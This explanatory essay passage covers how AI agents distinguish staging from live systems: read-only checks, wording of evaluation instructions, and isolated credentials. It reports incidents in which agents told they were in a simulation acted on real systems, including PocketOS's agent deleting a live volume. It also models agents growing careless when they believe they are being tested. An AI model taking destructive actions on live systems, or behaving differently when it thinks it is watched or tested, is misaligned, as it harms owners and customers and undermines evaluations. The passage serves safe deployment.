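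An agent should make these checks without changing anything. If it adds a dummy product to a shop's database to see whether it appears on the public website, a customer may order the product before the agent can remove it. Similarly, an email sent to see whether it arrives may reach a real person. A check that writes or sends something is a test call, made before the agent knows whether test calls are safe. Since even a read request can leak private information, the agent should start with settings files and the owner's records.

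If the checks disagree or reveal nothing, the agent should treat the system as live. The *Model Spec* has a similar rule with an exception for explicit instructions, but in the evaluation incidents the models' prompt stated that they were in a simulation. An explicit statement like this is good evidence, but it shouldn't outweigh clear signs that the system is live.

The wording of such statements also matters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone has left the connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, whereas the claim is false and may lead the model to treat a real website as part of the exercise. Similarly, "Don't email customers" is safer than "This is staging, so no emails will go out".

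Anthropic also asks partners to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation. Owners of ordinary staging systems could do the same and give agents credentials that work only there. With such credentials, PocketOS's agent would have received a permission error when it tried to delete the live volume. Restricting credentials is better than relying on the agent to recognise which environment it is in, because it works even when the agent is wrong.

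An agent that becomes much less careful whenever a system looks like a test can cause a lot of harm through rare mistakes. Suppose it makes one risky call a day on systems it believes are live and 50 a day on systems it believes are tests. If 2 per cent of those 50 calls reach a live system, that is one risky live call a day, as many as it makes on systems it believes are live. The mistakes also tend to cluster, because an agent that takes a live system for a test is wrong about every call it makes there.

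Treating every test system as live would be too cautious, though. People build staging environments so that they can do things like delete all the records and see what happens, and an agent that refuses to do so loses most of the benefit. The agent can reasonably experiment more freely once the owner has confirmed that the environment is isolated and the agent has checked that the credentials for the call can't reach anything live.
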